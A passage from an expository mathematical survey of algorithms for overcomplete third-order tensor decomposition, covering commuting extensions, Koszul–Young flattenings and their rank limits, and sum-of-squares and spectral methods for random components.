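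All these matrices are diagonal in the same basis, so they commute, which means that the commutator [N_k, N_l] = N_kN_l − N_lN_k is zero. With more than n components, the normalised slices generally don't commute. Strassen showed that the rank of a commutator limits how small the surplus can be:

rank(T) ≥ n + ½ rank [N_2, N_3].

The same bound holds for border rank.

The proof uses larger matrices that do commute. A commuting extension of N_2, …, N_p consists of r×r matrices Z_2, …, Z_p that commute with each other and have N_2, …, N_p as their upper left n×n blocks. We write P_k for the upper right block of Z_k, Q_k for the lower left and S_k for the lower right.

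A decomposition into r components gives such an extension. We absorb T_1⁻¹ into A and rescale the components so that every third factor has first entry 1. If a first entry is zero, we first replace T_1 with a random combination of slices. The normalised slices are then N_k = A D_k Bᵀ, with ABᵀ = I_n. A and B are n×r, and we can add r − n rows to each to get square matrices A′ and B′ with A′B′ᵀ = I. The matrices Z_k = A′D_kB′ᵀ are diagonal in a common basis, so they commute, and their upper left n×n blocks are the N_k.

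Now compare the upper left blocks of Z_kZ_l and Z_lZ_k. They are equal, so

[N_k, N_l] = P_lQ_k − P_kQ_l.

Each P block has r − n columns, so each product has rank at most r − n, and the commutator has rank at most 2(r − n). Solving for r gives Strassen's bound.

### Koiran's algorithm

Koiran reverses this argument. His algorithm computes the extension from the tensor and then obtains the components from the extension:

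1. Normalise. Replace the first slice by a random combination M of all the slices, and compute N_k = M⁻¹T_k for k = 2, …, p.
2. Compute a commuting extension Z_2, …, Z_p of size r.
3. Diagonalise. Stack the r×r identity and the matrices Z_k into an r×r×p tensor. It has r components with linearly independent first factors and linearly independent second factors, so Jennrich's algorithm finds them.
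4. Cut back. Keep only the first n entries of each first and second factor, and multiply the shortened first factors by M. Then adjust the first entry of each third factor to undo the mixing in step 1.

*On the Uniqueness and Computation of Commuting Extensions* (Koiran, 2024) solves step 2, the main step, using only linear equations. By the commutator formula, the column space of [N_2, N_3] lies in the sum of the column spaces of P_2 and P_3, and that of [N_2, N_4] lies in the sum of the column spaces of P_2 and P_4. If the column spaces of P_2, P_3 and P_4 overlap as little as possible, the column spaces of the two commutators intersect in exactly the column space of P_2. Any basis of this space can serve as the columns of P_2, because a different choice only changes the r − n extra coordinates, which step 4 deletes.

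The column spaces of P_3 and P_4 follow in the same way. Since the column spaces of P_2 and P_3 share only the zero vector, [N_2, N_3] splits uniquely into the terms P_3Q_2 and P_2Q_3. P_2 is known, so the second term gives Q_3. The commutator [N_3, N_4] then gives P_4, and similar equations give the remaining P and Q blocks. Comparing the upper right blocks of Z_kZ_l and Z_lZ_k gives linear equations for the S blocks. Finally, the algorithm checks that the resulting matrices commute.

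### The uniqueness theorem and its ceiling

Koiran proves that T has rank r and a unique decomposition if it has a decomposition into r terms and meets these conditions:

- no two third factors are parallel;
- some combination M of the slices is invertible;
- for any three of the normalised slices N_k, N_l and N_m, each commutator has a column space of dimension 2(r − n), and the column spaces of any two of the commutators together span 3(r − n) dimensions.

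These dimensions are the largest possible, since two commutators of three matrices involve three P blocks with r − n columns each. Strassen's bound then implies that the rank is at least r. The decomposition is unique because the commuting extension is unique up to a change of basis in the extra coordinates, and Jennrich's theorem applies to the enlarged tensor.

The third condition also sets the ceiling. The column spaces lie in a space of n dimensions, so 3(r − n) ≤ n, which means

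r ≤ 4n/3.

Koiran proves that generic components meet all the conditions when their number is between n and 4n/3 and there are at least four slices. For n = 512, this allows up to 682 components. For a particular tensor, we can check the conditions on the slices by computing ranks, then compare the third factors once the algorithm has found them.

It may be possible to relax the condition on parallel third factors. In *Tensor decomposition beyond uniqueness, with an application to the minrank problem*, Koiran and Oliveira (2025) merge all components that share a third factor into a single term, the tensor product of a matrix and a vector. If the first factors are linearly independent and so are the second factors, this coarser decomposition is unique and their algorithm finds it efficiently. They suggest replacing Jennrich's algorithm in step 3 with this algorithm, and expect the change to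 extend the method to more tensors.

### The 4×4×4 example

The example array has five components, so r − n = 1, and the ceiling of 16/3 allows it. Its first slice has rank 2 and cannot serve for normalising. A random combination of slices works, but so does their plain sum M, which has 5 on the diagonal and 4 elsewhere. With N_k = M⁻¹T_k, the matrix 17[N_2, N_3] has the rows

(0, −1, 1, 0), (1, 0, −2, 1), (−1, 2, 0, −1), (0, −1, 1, 0).

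The second and third rows add up to −2 times the first, so this matrix has rank 2 = 2(r − n). By Strassen's bound, the array has rank at least 4 + 1 = 5.

The column space of [N_2, N_3] contains the vectors (1, −3, 1, 1) and (1, 1, −3, 1), and that of [N_2, N_4] contains (1, −3, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 1, −3). Together the two column spaces span 3 = 3(r − n) dimensions, and by symmetry the same holds for the other pairs of commutators, so the theorem applies. The two spaces share only the direction (1, −3, 1, 1), and we can take this vector as P_2. The equations then give Z_2 as the 5×5 matrix with N_2 in the upper left, (1, −3, 1, 1) as the rest of the last column, (1, −3, 1, 1)/68 as the rest of the last row, and 1/4 in the corner. Z_3 and Z_4 have the same form, with the −3 in third and fourth place respectively.

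The transposes of these matrices have the common eigenvectors

(1, 0, 0, 0, −4), (0, 1, 0, 0, −4), (0, 0, 1, 0, −4), (0, 0, 0, 1, −4) and (1, 1, 1, 1, 1).

We can find them by diagonalising the transpose of Z_2 + 2Z_3 + 3Z_4, whose eigenvalues for these vectors are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 1.5. The vectors are linearly independent in five dimensions. Deleting their last entries gives e_1, …, e_4 and the all-ones vector, which are the factors of the array.

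### Why the extension must be diagonalisable

The extension that comes from a decomposition is diagonalisable, meaning that each Z_k is diagonal in some basis. Koiran shows that if the slices of a real or complex tensor have an invertible linear combination, the tensor has rank at most r exactly when, for some such combination M, the matrices M⁻¹T_k have a diagonalisable commuting extension of size r.

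The size of a commuting extension gives little information about the tensor's rank unless the extension is diagonalisable. Any set of n×n matrices N_k has a commuting extension of size 2n, even when the tensor's rank is far above 2n. One such extension has N_k in both left blocks and −N_k in both right blocks, and its matrices commute because the product of any two is zero. A tuple with a diagonalisable extension of size 2n therefore also has this second one, so the uniqueness argument cannot reach r = 2n without a new idea. Kothari and colleagues note that their flattening method, which approaches 2n components, has the same limit.

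Finding the size of the smallest diagonalisable commuting extension is NP-hard. Koiran's proof, which uses a construction by Shitov, takes an arbitrary n×n×p tensor T and places each slice in the upper right corner of a 2n×2n matrix that is zero elsewhere. These matrices commute because all their products are zero, but only the zero matrix among them is diagonalisable. Their smallest diagonalisable commuting extension has size 2n + rank(T), so computing that size is at least as hard as computing tensor rank. This hardness does not affect tensors that meet the conditions of the uniqueness theorem, because the linear equations of step 2 then have only one solution up to the change of basis. For extensions that need not be diagonalisable, Koiran lists the worst-case complexity as unknown.

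### Four slices and three

A 512×512×4 array has about a million entries, compared with 134 million in the full cube. The table shows how many generic components each method can find in arrays with 512×512 slices.

| Number of slices | Sivan's algorithm | Koiran's algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 512 | does not apply |
| 4 | 513 | 682 |
| 512 | 767 | 682 |

With four slices, Sivan's algorithm handles at most n + 1 components, the limit of Kruskal's condition. The limit for Koiran's method is the same with 512 slices as with four, so Sivan's algorithm handles more components on a full cube. According to Koiran, the method of Kothari and colleagues needs at least 18 slices.

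Koiran's algorithm, like Sivan's, assumes exact arithmetic. Errors in the slices generally give the commutators full rank. Koiran leaves analyzing numerical precision to future work.

With three slices, there are only two normalised matrices and one commutator. Its column space is the sum of the column spaces of P_2 and P_3, and there is no other commutator to separate them. Adding a linear combination of the three slices as a fourth slice does not help, because its commutator with N_2 is a multiple of [N_2, N_3]. Koiran proves that for generic components the commutator's rank is exactly 2(r − n) up to r = 3n/2, so we can still count the components even though we cannot find them. Elena-Mădălina Persu tried to turn Strassen's bound into a decomposition algorithm in a 2018 thesis, but Koiran describes that algorithm as conjectural.

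Non-uniqueness does not seem to be the obstacle. For n×n×3 arrays the counting limit is 3n²/(2n + 1), or 767 components for n = 512. Koiran gives a pair of 2×2 matrices whose commuting extensions of size 3 differ by more than a change of basis, but the corresponding 2×2×3 array has a counting limit of 2.4, so a decomposition into three components could not be unique anyway.

Koiran called the case of three slices completely open, even for r = 1.01n, and no solution seems to have appeared since. Koiran and Oliveira name only two algorithms for generic overcomplete tensors of order three, one by Koiran and one by Kothari and colleagues. Sivan's later algorithm handles at most n components when there are three slices.

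In *Polynomial Bounds on Degeneration Order from Commutativity Properties of Tensor Slices*, Ganesh, Koiran and Oliveira (2026) study three-slice tensors, but they ask how complicated a family of rank-r tensors must be to approximate a tensor of border rank r. For that question, three slices are easier than four. Motzkin and Taussky proved that two commuting matrices are always a limit of pairs that are diagonal in a common basis, but three commuting matrices need not be a limit of such triples. Ganesh and colleagues think further progress in the overcomplete case may depend on understanding the geometry of commuting matrices better.

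## Koszul–Young flattenings: up to twice the dimension, and why not further

In an n×n×n tensor, Koiran's algorithm finds up to 4n/3 generic components and Sivan's up to 3n/2. For large enough n, the algorithm of Kothari and colleagues gets arbitrarily close to 2n. They took the idea from complexity theory. Garg, Kayal and Saha had shown that a technique for proving that polynomials are hard to compute can also be used to decompose them, and Kothari and colleagues decompose tensors with a technique for proving lower bounds on tensor rank. Their method starts with rank detection, which only counts the components.

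### Counting components with a matrix

Let M be a linear map from tensors to matrices such that M(a⊗b⊗c) has rank at most m for all vectors a, b and c. Then M sends a sum of r rank-one tensors to a matrix of rank at most rm, so every tensor T has rank at least rank M(T)/m. If T is a sum of r rank-one tensors and M(T) has rank exactly rm, the ranks of the terms add up and the bound equals r. This requires rm to be no larger than the matrix's shorter side.

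The plain n×n² flattening has m = 1 and n rows, so it can count at most n components. A flattening can count more than n only if its shorter side is greater than nm.

In this section, slices fix the first index, so T_i is the matrix with entries T_ijk. The smallest useful map arranges three slices in a 3n×3n matrix with the block rows

(−T_2, −T_3, 0), (T_1, 0, −T_3), (0, T_1, T_2).

For a single component a⊗b⊗c, every block is a multiple of bcᵀ. The multiples form a 3×3 matrix K(a) with the rows

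(−a_2, −a_3, 0), (a_1, 0, −a_3), (0, a_1, a_2).

If we multiply these rows by a_1, a_2 and a_3, they add up to zero, so K(a) has rank at most 2. The rank is exactly 2 unless all three entries of a are zero. Each component takes up 2 of the 3n available dimensions, so the method can handle at most 3n/2 components.

If T_1 is invertible, eliminating the two T_1 blocks from this matrix leaves a matrix with the same rank as Strassen's commutator [N_2, N_3], where N_k = T_1⁻¹T_k. The full matrix therefore has rank 2n + rank [N_2, N_3], and half of that is Strassen's lower bound on the rank of T. Kothari and colleagues credit Persu's 2018 thesis with the proof that, for up to 3n/2 generic components, half the matrix's rank equals the number of components.

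The 4×4×4 array with 2 on the diagonal and 1 elsewhere shows why we may need to mix the slices. The component e_4⊗e_4⊗e_4 is zero in the first three slices, so a matrix built from them contains only four components and has rank at most 8. If we replace T_1 by the sum of all four slices, which is invertible, and keep T_2 and T_3, the commutator has rank 2, as in the previous section, so the 12×12 matrix has rank 2·4 + 2 = 10. Dividing by 2 gives the correct number of components, 5. Three random combinations of slices also give rank 10, because five components give rank at most 10 and almost all choices of weights give at least as high a rank as this one.

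### The general construction

Landsberg and Ottaviani introduced larger matrices of this kind to prove lower bounds on rank. Kothari and colleagues' version uses q slices and a number p smaller than q. The matrix has one block row for each set S of p slice numbers and one block column for each set U of p + 1 slice numbers. If U is S plus one more number i, the block in row S and column U is T_i, with a minus sign if an odd number of members of U are smaller than i. All other blocks are zero. The 3n×3n matrix above is the case p = 1, q = 3.

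For an n_1×n_2×n_3 tensor, the matrix has binom(q, p)·n_2 rows and binom(q, p+1)·n_3 columns, where binom(q, p) is the number of ways to choose p items from q. A component a⊗b⊗c again gives the Kronecker product of bcᵀ with a matrix K(a), whose entries are 0 or ±a_i. To find the rank of K(a), we can change the basis so that a becomes (1, 0, …, 0). The row for a p-element set S then has one nonzero entry, in the column for S ∪ {1}, if S doesn't contain 1, and is zero otherwise. There are binom(q−1, p) sets S that don't contain 1, and each gives a different column, so K(a) has rank binom(q−1, p).

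Dividing the two sides of the matrix by this rank gives two ceilings:

r ≤ n_2·q/(q − p) and r ≤ n_3·q/(p + 1).

The first rises with p and the second falls. For large q they are nearly equal when p/q is about n_3/(n_2 + n_3), and both are then close to n_2 + n_3. For a cube with q = 2p + 1, the ceiling is 2n − n/(p + 1), which is 3n/2 for p = 1, 5n/3 for p = 2 and 7n/4 for p = 3.

A ceiling shows only that the matrix has room. Kothari and colleagues also prove that the ranks of generic components do add up, as long as r is at most

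(n_2 + n_3)(1 − (1 + α)/q) − q,

where α is the ratio of the longer to the shorter of n_2 and n_3. Their proof writes the matrix as a product of two factors and finds, in a suitable determinant of each factor, one monomial that no other term can cancel.

### From the count to the components

When the ranks add up, the column space of the matrix contains the full column space of every component's own matrix. The algorithm uses this to find the components:

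1. Build the matrix and compute its column space. It is the span of all products z⊗b_s, where z is a column of K(a_s).
2. Intersect this space with a sparse one. The column of K(a_s) for the set U = {1, …, p+1} is zero except in the p + 1 rows whose sets lie inside U, and its entries there are the first p + 1 entries of a_s, up to sign. The algorithm therefore looks for vectors in the column space that are zero in all other block rows. After a correction of signs, these include the products d_s⊗b_s, where d_s consists of the first p + 1 entries of a_s.
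3. Write the vectors as (p+1)×n_2 matrices and find the rank-one matrices among them with Johnston and colleagues' search. This gives every d_s and b_s up to scale.
4. Repeat the first three steps with the second and third indices swapped and q − p − 1 in place of p. This gives every c_s, together with the first q − p entries of the a_s that belongs to it.
5. Match each b with its c by comparing the entries of a_s that both passes have found.
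6. Solve linear equations for the complete vectors a_s, as in Jennrich's algorithm.

For example, when p = 1 and q = 3, the column in step 2 is (−a_2, a_1, 0), so the algorithm searches the column space for vectors whose last block is zero.

In this smallest case, the method can count more components than it can find. The column space has dimension 2r, and the vectors whose last block is zero form a space of dimension 2n. Both lie in a space of dimension 3n, so their intersection has dimension at least 2r − n. When r exceeds n, this is more than r, so step 2 produces spurious vectors as well as the r products. The same dimension argument allows up to 7n/5 components to be found for p = 2 and q = 5, and the gap between how many components the method can find and how many it can count closes as p grows.

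The 4×4×4 array is too small for the method. It has only four slices, so in at least one of the two passes, step 3 has to find five rank-one matrices in a space of 2×4 matrices. The search has to force ten unknowns to zero, but a 2×4 matrix has only six minors, which give too few equations. The flattening gives the correct number of components, five, but the algorithm can't find them, whereas Sivan's and Koiran's algorithms can.

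### A uniqueness theorem that a computer can check

The algorithm comes with a list of eleven conditions. If a decomposition into r terms meets them, it is the only one with r terms and the algorithm finds it. The conditions require the following:

- the first entry of every a_s is nonzero, and the first min(p+1, q−p) entries of any two vectors a_s and a_t are not parallel;
- the products d_s⊗b_s are linearly independent, and so are the corresponding products with c_s from the second pass and the products b_s⊗c_s;
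- the large matrix has rank exactly r·binom(q−1, p) in both passes;
- the sparse intersection contains no spurious vectors in either pass;
- the search for rank-one matrices has no spurious solutions in either pass.

The proof relies mainly on the rank condition. Suppose T had a second decomposition into r terms. Each of its terms adds at most binom(q−1, p) to the rank of the matrix, and the rank is r times that number, so each term must add exactly that much. The column space of each new term's matrix therefore lies in the column space from step 1, and the new products of d and b lie in the intersection from step 2. The only rank-one matrices in that intersection are multiples of the old products, so the new terms have the same vectors b as the old ones, up to scale. The second pass gives the same result for the vectors c, and linear independence then determines the vectors a.

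Each of the eleven conditions concerns either the rank of a matrix or whether vectors are parallel, so we can check them all in polynomial time for fixed q. Kothari and colleagues describe the theorem as the first with explicit conditions to go beyond Kruskal's limit of 3n/2. If a tensor fails because a quantity happens to be zero, as the 4×4×4 array does with its first three slices, changing the basis or reordering the indices may help.

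### What the theorem guarantees at realistic sizes

For generic components, Kothari and colleagues prove that all eleven conditions hold if r is at most

(n_2 + n_3)(1 − (3 + α)/q) − q³/4,

provided q is at least (4 + 5α)(1 + 1/α) and p is q·n_3/(n_2 + n_3), rounded down. For a cube, α = 1, so q must be at least 18 and the bound becomes

r ≤ 2n(1 − 4/q) − q³/4.

The first term approaches 2n as q grows, but the second subtracts a large amount that does not depend on n. With q = 18, the bound is 14n/9 − 1,458. This exceeds n, the limit of Jennrich's algorithm, only when n is above about 2,625, and larger values of q need even larger arrays. The bound first exceeds Kruskal's limit of 3n/2 when n is about 19,450, with q = 21. For n = 512, the bound is negative.

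The formula is a simplification, and the conditions in the proof guarantee more. For cubes with q = 2p + 1, they include these two limits:

- r ≤ t·p(p + 1)(2p + 1), where t is the largest whole number with t·p((p + 1)² + 2) ≤ n;
- r ≤ p(n − 1)/4, which comes from the search for rank-one matrices.

With n = 512 and p = 7, the largest possible t is 1, since 7·66 = 462. The first limit is then 7·8·15 = 840 and the second is 894, so the theorem's conditions hold for 840 generic components. Sivan's algorithm can find 767 components and Koiran's can find 682. By the same calculation, the method finds more than n components when n is at least 190.

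The table gives the results for n = 512. The last two columns follow from the conditions in the proofs, before simplification.

| p | q | Side of the matrix | Rank per component | Generic components counted | Generic components found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1,536 | 2 | 768 | 127 |
| 3 | 7 | 17,920 | 20 | 896 | 383 |
| 7 | 15 | 3,294,720 | 3,432 | 960 | 840 |
| 15 | 31 | 154 billion | 155 million | 992 | no guarantee |

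The result is mainly theoretical because the matrices are so large. For 840 components, the algorithm needs the column space of a matrix with over three million rows, whereas Sivan's algorithm finds 767 components from matrices with 1,536 rows. The running time is polynomial in n for any fixed distance from 2n, but the size of the matrix grows roughly like 2^q, and q must grow in inverse proportion to that distance.

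The bounds are sufficient but not necessary, so smaller matrices may work better than the table suggests. For p = 3, the limit of 383 comes from the search for rank-one matrices, and Dastidar and colleagues have since raised the threshold for that search. Judging by the numbers of equations and unknowns, the theorem's conditions could hold for up to 835 components with p = 3. If a single tensor satisfies these conditions, then almost all tensors with the same n, r, p and q do too, because each condition amounts to some determinant being nonzero. Nobody seems to have published such a test.

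The generic theorem doesn't cover symmetric tensors. Kothari and colleagues list the symmetric case as an open problem, and no extension seems to have appeared since. For symmetric n×n×n tensors, Sivan's algorithm therefore still appears to have the best guarantee, at 767 components for n = 512. But a researcher could run the eleven checks on a symmetric tensor, and one success would settle almost all symmetric tensors with the same parameters.

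Like Sivan's and Koiran's algorithms, this one assumes exact entries. Kothari and colleagues leave its error tolerance to future work, which would first require analyzing how errors affect the search for rank-one matrices.

### Why flattenings of this type stop at n_2 + n_3

Replacing K(a) with a better-chosen matrix does not help. Kothari and colleagues consider every flattening that sends a⊗b⊗c to the product of bcᵀ with a matrix A(a) whose entries are linear in a. Let m be the rank of A(a) for generic a. A lemma by Efremenko and colleagues splits A(a) into two parts. The columns of the first part lie in an m-dimensional space that is the same for every a, and the rows of the second part lie in another such space.

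When we add up r components, the first parts sum to a matrix whose columns lie in a space of m·n_2 dimensions, so its rank is at most m·n_2 however large r is. The second parts sum to a matrix of rank at most m·n_3, so the whole flattening has rank at most m(n_2 + n_3). If the flattening's rank equals rm, the sum of the components' ranks, then r is at most n_2 + n_3. Koszul–Young flattenings approach this bound.

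The same lemma covers linear flattenings that treat all three factors in a complicated way. For cubes, the flattening splits into eight parts, six with rank at most mn and two with rank at most m, so the ranks can add up only for r ≤ 6n + 2. This left open whether some other linear flattening could be used to count up to, say, 5n components. Kothari and colleagues asked for the best constant, which they had narrowed to between 2 and 6.

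Lovitz (2026), in *Explicit tensors beyond the linear flattening barrier*, gives the answer 2. For any linear flattening of an n×n×n tensor, the largest rank that the matrix can have, divided by the largest rank that it has for a rank-one tensor, is at most

2n²/(n + 1) = 2n − 2 + 2/(n + 1).

The ranks can therefore add up for at most 2n − 2 components when n is 2 or more.

The proof averages over random rank-one tensors. Let N be the largest rank of the flattening, and keep only N suitable rows and N suitable columns. Lovitz shows that one can rescale the resulting N×N matrices so that all row and column directions have equal weight. Draw a, b and c at random from the unit sphere, and let σ_1, σ_2, … be the singular values of the matrix for a⊗b⊗c. The average of Σσ_i² is N/n³, and the average of Σσ_i⁴ is at most 2N/(n⁴(n + 1)). The matrix has rank at most m, so (Σσ_i²)² ≤ m·Σσ_i⁴. Taking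 averages gives N²/n⁶ ≤ 2mN/(n⁴(n + 1)), which rearranges to the bound N/m ≤ 2n²/(n + 1).

When n is odd, the Koszul flattening with q = n and p = (n − 1)/2 attains the bound. For n = 512, the bound is 1,022 components. The Koszul flattening with 511 slices attains it, but has more than 10^150 rows. Sivan's matrix Ω_p is also a linear flattening once the weights are fixed, so the bound applies to it.

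Lovitz's paper is a preprint dated 7 October 2026, so other mathematicians have had little time to check it. Lovitz reports using GPT-6 Astra at every stage, including to find the proofs of the main results, and then verifying and simplifying those proofs. The proof of the upper bound takes only a few pages of linear algebra.

Lower bounds on rank can go further than flattenings alone allow. The same paper constructs explicit n×n×n tensors of border rank at least 3n − 11n^(3/4), which exceeds 2n once n is above 14,641. The proof first removes about n from the border rank by restricting the tensor to a smaller space, then applies a Koszul flattening to what remains. The proof doesn't give a way to find the components. Kothari and colleagues make the same point about an older explicit tensor of rank about 3n.

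### Flattenings with polynomial entries

The entries of the matrix could also be polynomials of higher degree in the entries of T. If they have degree two, every pair of components contributes its own term to the matrix. If the matrix had about n³ rows and each of these terms had constant rank, there would be room for about n³ pairs, and so about n^(3/2) components.

Kothari and colleagues prove that this can't work for large n. If the entries have degree d and the ranks add up over all sets of d different components, then r is at most 64d²n for a cube, which is a constant times n when d is fixed. The constant is so large that the bound excludes very little for moderate n. For d = 2 and n = 512, the bound is 131,072, more than the 87,495 components that can be unique at that size. It also leaves open whether polynomial flattenings could improve on 2n by a constant factor, which Kothari and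 colleagues list as another open problem.

Quadratic flattenings do give better lower bounds on border rank in some cases. *Nonlinear methods for tensors* (Doležálek and Michałek, 2026) multiplies several copies of a tensor together before flattening the result, and shows that under mild assumptions certain quadratic versions improve on Koszul flattenings. Its main example, the tangency flattening, can prove that a tensor has border rank above n in cases where the known linear flattenings can't. Each ordered pair of different components contributes at most n − 2 dimensions, so a tensor of rank r gives a matrix of rank at most r(r − 1)(n − 2). One side of the matrix is n³, so when n is 5 or more, these contributions can all be independent only if there are at most n + 1 components. The tangency flattening is therefore better at telling apart tensors of rank near n than at counting many components.

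*Geometric and homological interpretations of tensor flattenings* (Doležálek, Jagiełła and colleagues, 2026) explains part of this success. It proves that, for tensors that describe multiplication in a finite-dimensional commutative algebra, the rank of the tangency flattening and the dimension of a certain tangent space determine each other. Geometers already use that dimension to test whether the algebra is a limit of the simplest ones.

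All these upper limits apply only to flattenings whose ranks add across components. An algorithm could still compute the number of components from some other function of a matrix's rank, or use no flattening at all. Kothari and colleagues take their results as a sign that efficient algorithms may be unable to find many more than n generic components, but they have not proved this.

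## Random components, and the gap between what is unique and what can be computed

For n = 512, generic decompositions are unique up to at least 87,494 components, but the algorithms for generic components handle fewer than 1,024. Algorithms for random components handle up to roughly n^(3/2), or 11,585. They start from the idea that random components lie near the peaks of a function that we can compute from the tensor.

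### Peaks of the cubic form

Let T be the sum of the terms a_s⊗a_s⊗a_s, where a_1, …, a_r are independent random unit vectors. For any unit vector x, multiply the entries of T by the matching entries of x⊗x⊗x and add up the products. This gives the cubic form

f(x) = ⟨T, x⊗x⊗x⟩ = ⟨a_1, x⟩³ + … + ⟨a_r, x⟩³.

At x = a_1, the first term is 1. The other terms are cubes of inner products of size about 1/√n, and they largely cancel because their signs are random. Their sum is typically about √(15r)/n^(3/2), or 0.04 for n = 512 and r = 11,585. At a random point x, no term is large, and the whole sum is about this small. The function is therefore close to 1 at the components and close to 0 almost everywhere else.

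The peaks do not lie exactly at the components. The gradient of f at a_1 is 3(a_1 + e), where e is the sum of the vectors ⟨a_s, a_1⟩²a_s over the other components. The vector e has length about √(3r)/n and shifts the peak away from a_1 by roughly that distance. For n = 512 and r = 1,000 the shift is about 0.11, so a search for peaks finds approximate components that need refining.

The method depends on the components being nearly orthogonal, which they are not in the 4×4×4 array with 2 on the diagonal and 1 elsewhere. The array's cubic form is x_1³ + … + x_4³ + (x_1 + … + x_4)³. On the unit sphere, its only maximum is 8.5, at (½, ½, ½, ½). The value is 2 at e_1 and increases as x turns from e_1 towards the all-ones vector. A search for peaks would therefore find only one of the five components.

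### Where n^(3/2) comes from

A search for peaks could also be misled by false peaks, directions in which many small terms happen to add up. As a rough estimate, the number of clearly different directions in n dimensions grows exponentially with n, and the largest of that many random values is about √n times the typical one. The highest false peak would then be on the order of √r/n, which stays small until r approaches n². The largest number of components that can be unique is also of order n². The true peaks should therefore stand out even when r is well above n^(3/2), but an efficient algorithm can't check exponentially many directions, so it needs a bound on f that covers all of them at once.

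Ge and Ma (2015), in *Decomposing Overcomplete 3rd Order Tensors using Sum-of-Squares Algorithms*, found such a bound. The value f(x) is the inner product of x with the sum of the vectors ⟨a_s, x⟩²a_s, so the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

f(x)² ≤ Σ_s ⟨a_s, x⟩⁴ + Σ_{s≠t} ⟨a_s, a_t⟩⟨a_s, x⟩²⟨a_t, x⟩².

The first sum is at most slightly more than 1. The second is the value at x⊗x of the quadratic form that belongs to the n²×n² matrix

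N = Σ_{s≠t} ⟨a_s, a_t⟩ (a_s⊗a_t)(a_s⊗a_t)ᵀ,

so it can't exceed the largest eigenvalue of N. The matrix has about r² terms with random signs and weights of size 1/√n. The squares of its eigenvalues therefore add up to about r²/n. If we spread this total evenly over n² eigenvalues, each eigenvalue has a size of about

√(r²/n³) = r/n^(3/2).

Ge and Ma prove that this estimate is correct up to logarithmic factors. The bound on f is close to 1 only if r is well below n^(3/2), which is where the threshold comes from.

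### The sum-of-squares method

Even with this bound, we still have to find the peaks. Maximising a cubic form over the sphere is NP-hard in general, so Ge and Ma use a relaxation, which is an easier problem whose solutions include those of the original one. Instead of one unit vector x, they look for a probability distribution over unit vectors that makes the average of f as large as possible. They describe this distribution only by its moments, the averages of all products of up to 12 coordinates of x. The unknown moments must meet three conditions:

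- the average of the constant 1 is 1;
- the average of the square of any polynomial of degree at most 6 is not negative;
- the average of ‖x‖² − 1 times any polynomial of degree at most 10 is zero.

The first and third conditions are linear equations. The second requires a matrix of moments to have no negative eigenvalues. Maximising a linear function under such conditions is a semidefinite programme, which computers can solve in time polynomial in its size.

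The solution may not be the moments of any real distribution, so Taveira Blomenhofer (2018), in *A new Algorithm for Overcomplete Tensor Decomposition based on Sums-of-Squares Optimisation*, calls its values "fake moments". They still satisfy every inequality that can be proved by writing the difference of the two sides as a sum of squares of low degree. Ge and Ma show that the bound on f can be proved this way, so the fake average of f can't be much larger than 1 either. This step takes polynomial time, but for n = 512 there are more than 10^23 products of up to 12 coordinates.

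The last step, rounding, extracts vectors from the fake moments. The average of x helps little because the solution usually mixes many peaks. Ge and Ma adapt a method by Barak, Kelner and Steurer, which multiplies the distribution by powers of ⟨g, x⟩ for random directions g until nearly all its weight lies near one component. This requires fake moments whose degree grows like log n, so the algorithm takes n^(O(log n)) steps, slightly more than polynomial time. The algorithm recovers components with random entries ±1/√n to within a distance of 0.1 when r is below n^(3/2) divided by a power of log n.

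Taveira Blomenhofer reports that a key lemma in Barak, Kelner and Steurer's rounding method contains an error and fails in the general case. The n^(3/2) range doesn't depend on that lemma, since later algorithms reach it with other rounding steps.

*Polynomial-time tensor decompositions with sum-of-squares* (Ma, Shi and Steurer, 2016) gives one of these algorithms and reduces the running time to polynomial by rounding with Jennrich's algorithm. The higher-degree fake moments form a higher-order tensor, so Jennrich's algorithm can separate the components after grouping indices, provided it works despite the difference between fake and true moments.

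Ma and colleagues add a condition that forces the fake distribution to spread evenly over the components. Without it, the distribution could be concentrated at the points a_s + εw, where the small vector w is the same for every component. Each point would be close to a component, but the contributions of w would add up and could dominate the eigenvectors. With the condition, a random weighting of the moments makes one component stand out often enough that a polynomial number of attempts finds every component.

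Their algorithm also tolerates errors in T much better than the algebraic algorithms for generic components do. When the errors are arranged as an n×n² matrix, the largest singular value of that matrix can be as large as a small constant. Independent Gaussian errors meet this condition if their standard deviation is well below 1/n, which is about 0.002 for n = 512. For comparison, the entries of a tensor with 11,585 random components and the same n are typically only about 0.009 in size.

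### Replacing the semidefinite programme

A polynomial-time algorithm can still be far too slow to run. *Fast algorithm for overcomplete order-3 tensor decomposition* (Ding, d'Orsi and colleagues, 2022) gives the running time of Ma and colleagues' algorithm as (rn)^C, with C at least 12. For n = 512 and r = 11,585, this is more than 10^80 steps.

Hopkins, Schramm and colleagues (2015), in *Fast spectral algorithms from sum-of-squares proofs*, avoid the semidefinite programme by constructing a matrix directly from T and computing its eigenvectors. Multiplying T by itself gives the sixth-order tensor with components a_s⊗…⊗a_s, plus cross terms that involve two different components. Without the cross terms, we could separate the components by grouping indices. The full product is large, so Hopkins and colleagues compress it with a partial trace, which sums over a pair of matching indices and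 leaves a smaller matrix. They choose the partial trace so that it shrinks the cross terms but preserves the components.

The result is an n²×n² matrix of the form

Σ_{s,t} ⟨a_s, Φa_t⟩ (a_s⊗a_t)(a_s⊗a_t)ᵀ,

where Φ is a random combination of the slices of T. The terms with s = t are the signal. Their weights have a typical size of 1 and differ from component to component, which allows the eigenvectors to separate them. The terms with s ≠ t are noise, with weights of about √r/n. We can estimate the eigenvalues of the noise as we did for N, by multiplying this weight by r/n. They are about r^(3/2)/n², which is small only when r is below n^(4/3), or 4,096 for n = 512. In this range, up to logarithmic factors, the algorithm finds one component in about n^3.257 steps, not much more than the n³ steps needed to read the tensor. Finding all of them takes r times as long.

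Ding and colleagues closed the gap between n^(4/3) and n^(3/2). They observed that the noise weights √r/n are unnecessarily large. Replacing Φ with the identity matrix reduces the weights to ⟨a_s, a_t⟩, which are only about 1/√n, and makes the noise exactly the matrix N from Ge and Ma's bound. But every component then has weight 1, so the eigenvectors can be arbitrary mixtures of the components, as in the rotation problem.

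To separate the components, Ding and colleagues join four copies of T into a tensor of order six. Arranged as an n³×n³ matrix, it still has noise of only about r/n^(3/2). The algorithm then proceeds as follows:

1. Keep only the r leading eigenvectors of this matrix, which removes most of the noise.
2. Rearrange the result into rectangular matrices and reduce any singular values above 1 to 1, so that no noise direction can dominate the next step.
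3. Contract two of the six indices with a random n×n matrix. This gives the components different weights, and the leading eigenvectors reveal some of them.
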